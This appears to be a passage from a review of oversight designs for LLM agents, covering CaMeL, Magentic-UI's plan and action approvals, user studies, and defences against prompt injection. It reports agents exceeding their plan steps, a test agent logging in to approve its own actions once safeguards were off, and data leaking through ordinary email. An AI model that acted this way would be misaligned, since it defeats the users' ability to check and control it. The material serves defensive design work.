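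Those losses came from the separation alone, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies. Garby and colleagues found that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent did about as well with checks on as CaMeL did with them off, so strict checking doesn't always have to lower success that much.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Foerster and colleagues note that this takes expertise in the subject and that users differ in what they are willing to share. As Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged, if the policies send too many doubtful calls to the user, CaMeL will have the same problem with approval fatigue as ordinary permission prompts.

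For work on a computer screen, Foerster and colleagues' system kept up to 57% of ordinary performance, counting a task as successful if any of five attempts worked. First attempts worked on only 28% of the same tasks. Retrying may be fine when changing a font, but not when sending a payment. The system used a modest 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent. Fides, a related design in which the planner writes one line at a time without seeing the data, used 29.6 times as many. Fides also gives a person much less to inspect at the start.

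### Magentic-UI's plan in plain words

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that works mainly in a web browser. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan and assigns steps to other agents, which might browse the web, write code or handle files. The Orchestrator can also assign a step to the user, as the TaskBoard's planner could.

In Magentic-UI, the user can edit the plan's steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing the plan as a Python program, as CaMeL does, but chose numbered steps in ordinary language because users would find a program harder to understand. They accepted that a plan in this form can't contain branches.

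Magentic-UI's plans are short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks Mozannar and colleagues used. A user can read such a plan in a few seconds, but a step such as "find the latest papers on this topic" leaves the browsing agent to choose every search and click. Mozannar and colleagues also often found agents doing more within a step than its description called for. A two-step plan therefore controls much less of the run than CaMeL's 52 lines of code.

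Magentic-UI does more than Claude Code's plan mode to keep the agent on its plan. The harness stores the steps as a list and tracks the current one. In each round, a model reports whether the step is complete, whether the task needs a new plan, and what the next agent should do. If it reports that a new plan is needed, the harness returns to planning and the user has to approve the new plan. If the model changes its approach without reporting it, the user gets no new plan to approve.

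The harness also checks every action before running it. Developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it, while scrolling needs no approval. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a second model decides whether to ask the user for approval. The table separates what code enforces from what depends on a model.

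| Point in the run | Enforced by code | Left to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No action before the user accepts the plan | Writing steps that match the request |
| Within a step | Agents run in isolated containers, and the browser needs approval for websites outside an allowed list | Choosing the actions and stopping when the step is complete |
| Change of plan | The user must approve the new plan | Reporting that the plan needs to change |
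| Risky action | Approval for every action marked always irreversible | Deciding whether a possibly irreversible action needs approval |
| Return of the browser | The agent waits until the user resumes the run | Noticing and keeping the user's changes |

Even the enforced approvals depend on keeping the agent away from the approval controls. In a test version with the safeguards switched off, Mozannar and colleagues got the agent to log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions. The normal version isolates the agent in containers and gives it a separate browser without the user's logins.

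### Taking the browser and giving it back

The user can take over the browser at any time by clicking in it. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an employee booking a shuttle wants a different seat, so she takes control, picks the seat and resumes the run with a message. While she has control, the interface reminds her to tell the agent about anything she changes.

The agent can learn about the new seat from her message or from their shared browser page. Screenshots help a lot because a model that can read web pages can recognise many changes that nobody programmed it to expect. When a person moved a battery on the TaskBoard, by contrast, the robot could find it again only if an engineer had written a routine for that.

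The model can detect a change and still misinterpret the reason for it. If the accepted plan asks for an aisle seat and the employee picks a window seat, the model may treat her choice as a mistake and reverse it. NASA's gas-transfer software had a manual setting that stopped it from overwriting an engineer's commands. To protect the seat in the same way, the harness would have to record that a person chose it and block any later change. Without that protection, the employee could write "I want the window seat, so leave it." That is probably enough for a shuttle seat, but it relies on the model to follow the instruction.

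Some changes don't appear on the page. If the employee cancels an old booking in another window, the agent gets this information only if she reports it or if the agent happens to visit the bookings page. Robot builders had the same difficulty with a loose fastener that no sensor could detect.

A fixed program can be worse at handback than a flexible agent. Suppose the shop's owner pays the paper supplier by hand while CaMeL's program is still reading the invoice. The program has no step that checks for an earlier payment, so it pays again. A flexible agent might notice the payment if it looked at the account history. In CaMeL, the planning model has to include that check when it writes the program.

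### Simulated users and twelve real ones

Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of human help by having models simulate the user. They used 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and calculation. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which was already well behind the best models at the time.

| Who helped | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
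|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| A simulated user on a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| A simulated user on GPT-4o, with a human-written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The small amount of help the agent received while working may explain only part of the improvement, because the simulated user also commented on the plan at the start and gave the final answer whenever the agent failed to produce one. The better-informed user gave the final answer in 18% of tasks. If most of those answers were right, much of the 21.6-point gain came from the user finishing the task rather than correcting the agent. The simulated user also revealed the answer in up to 6% of tasks, despite instructions to give only indirect guidance.

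Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in without being asked. That is true of an attentive person who knows the task, but real users also get distracted, and few start with a written solution.

The researchers then watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. The participants had to supervise three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing the price of aquarium passes with daily tickets. They gave the system an average usability score of 74.58 out of 100, and 75% found it easy to use, but only 41.7% wanted to use it frequently.

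Many participants edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add a preference. Four said the agent followed plans faithfully, but three complained that it hadn't incorporated their changes. Changing the plan during a run worked for some people and not for others, as one would expect when the effect of the new text depends on a model.

Six participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and four wanted the option to change the plan instead of just approving or refusing an action. Participants also varied in how carefully they checked the agent's work. One reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted the price anyway. The study didn't measure whether the controls helped participants finish faster or get better results, so it shows mainly that people can use them and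 often want to.

### A fixed program or a flexible agent with tight permissions

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction is worth accepting for paying invoices, because the steps rarely change and a wrong payment is hard to recover. The shop can also reuse the same program every month, so the owner has to read it carefully only once. In most of the tests by Oota and colleagues, enforcing a plan did not lower performance.

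The main danger is a program that is wrong from the start. If the owner meant 500 dollars to cover all of the month's invoices, the interpreter will still run the mistaken program and allow 500 for this one. The planning model never receives the invoices, which might have revealed the misunderstanding. The earliest planning robots had much the same weakness, although CaMeL's programs can branch on what the reading model returns.

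Flexibility matters more for repairing code, so the shop would do better using an ordinary agent in a sandbox, with a short list of files it may edit and no access to the live database. SecureClaw's result supports this choice. SecureClaw kept the usual loop of one tool call at a time, but it had a low rate of successful attacks and finished about twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL.

Permissions work less well when a tool has both harmless and harmful uses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, which lets the agent send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from and who may read them. A team could use such checks only for the few tools that send data or money and leave the rest of the agent flexible, but the harness would still have to track where the data came from throughout the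 run.

How strict the separation needs to be also depends on what it is meant to prevent. Willison argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is inadequate against attackers, because they will look for the remaining 1%. An agent that misunderstands a request isn't searching for gaps like that. If the shop's agent reads only the shop's own files and can't reach anything valuable, the owner may reasonably choose a flexible agent that she sometimes has to correct over a fixed program that often can't do the job.
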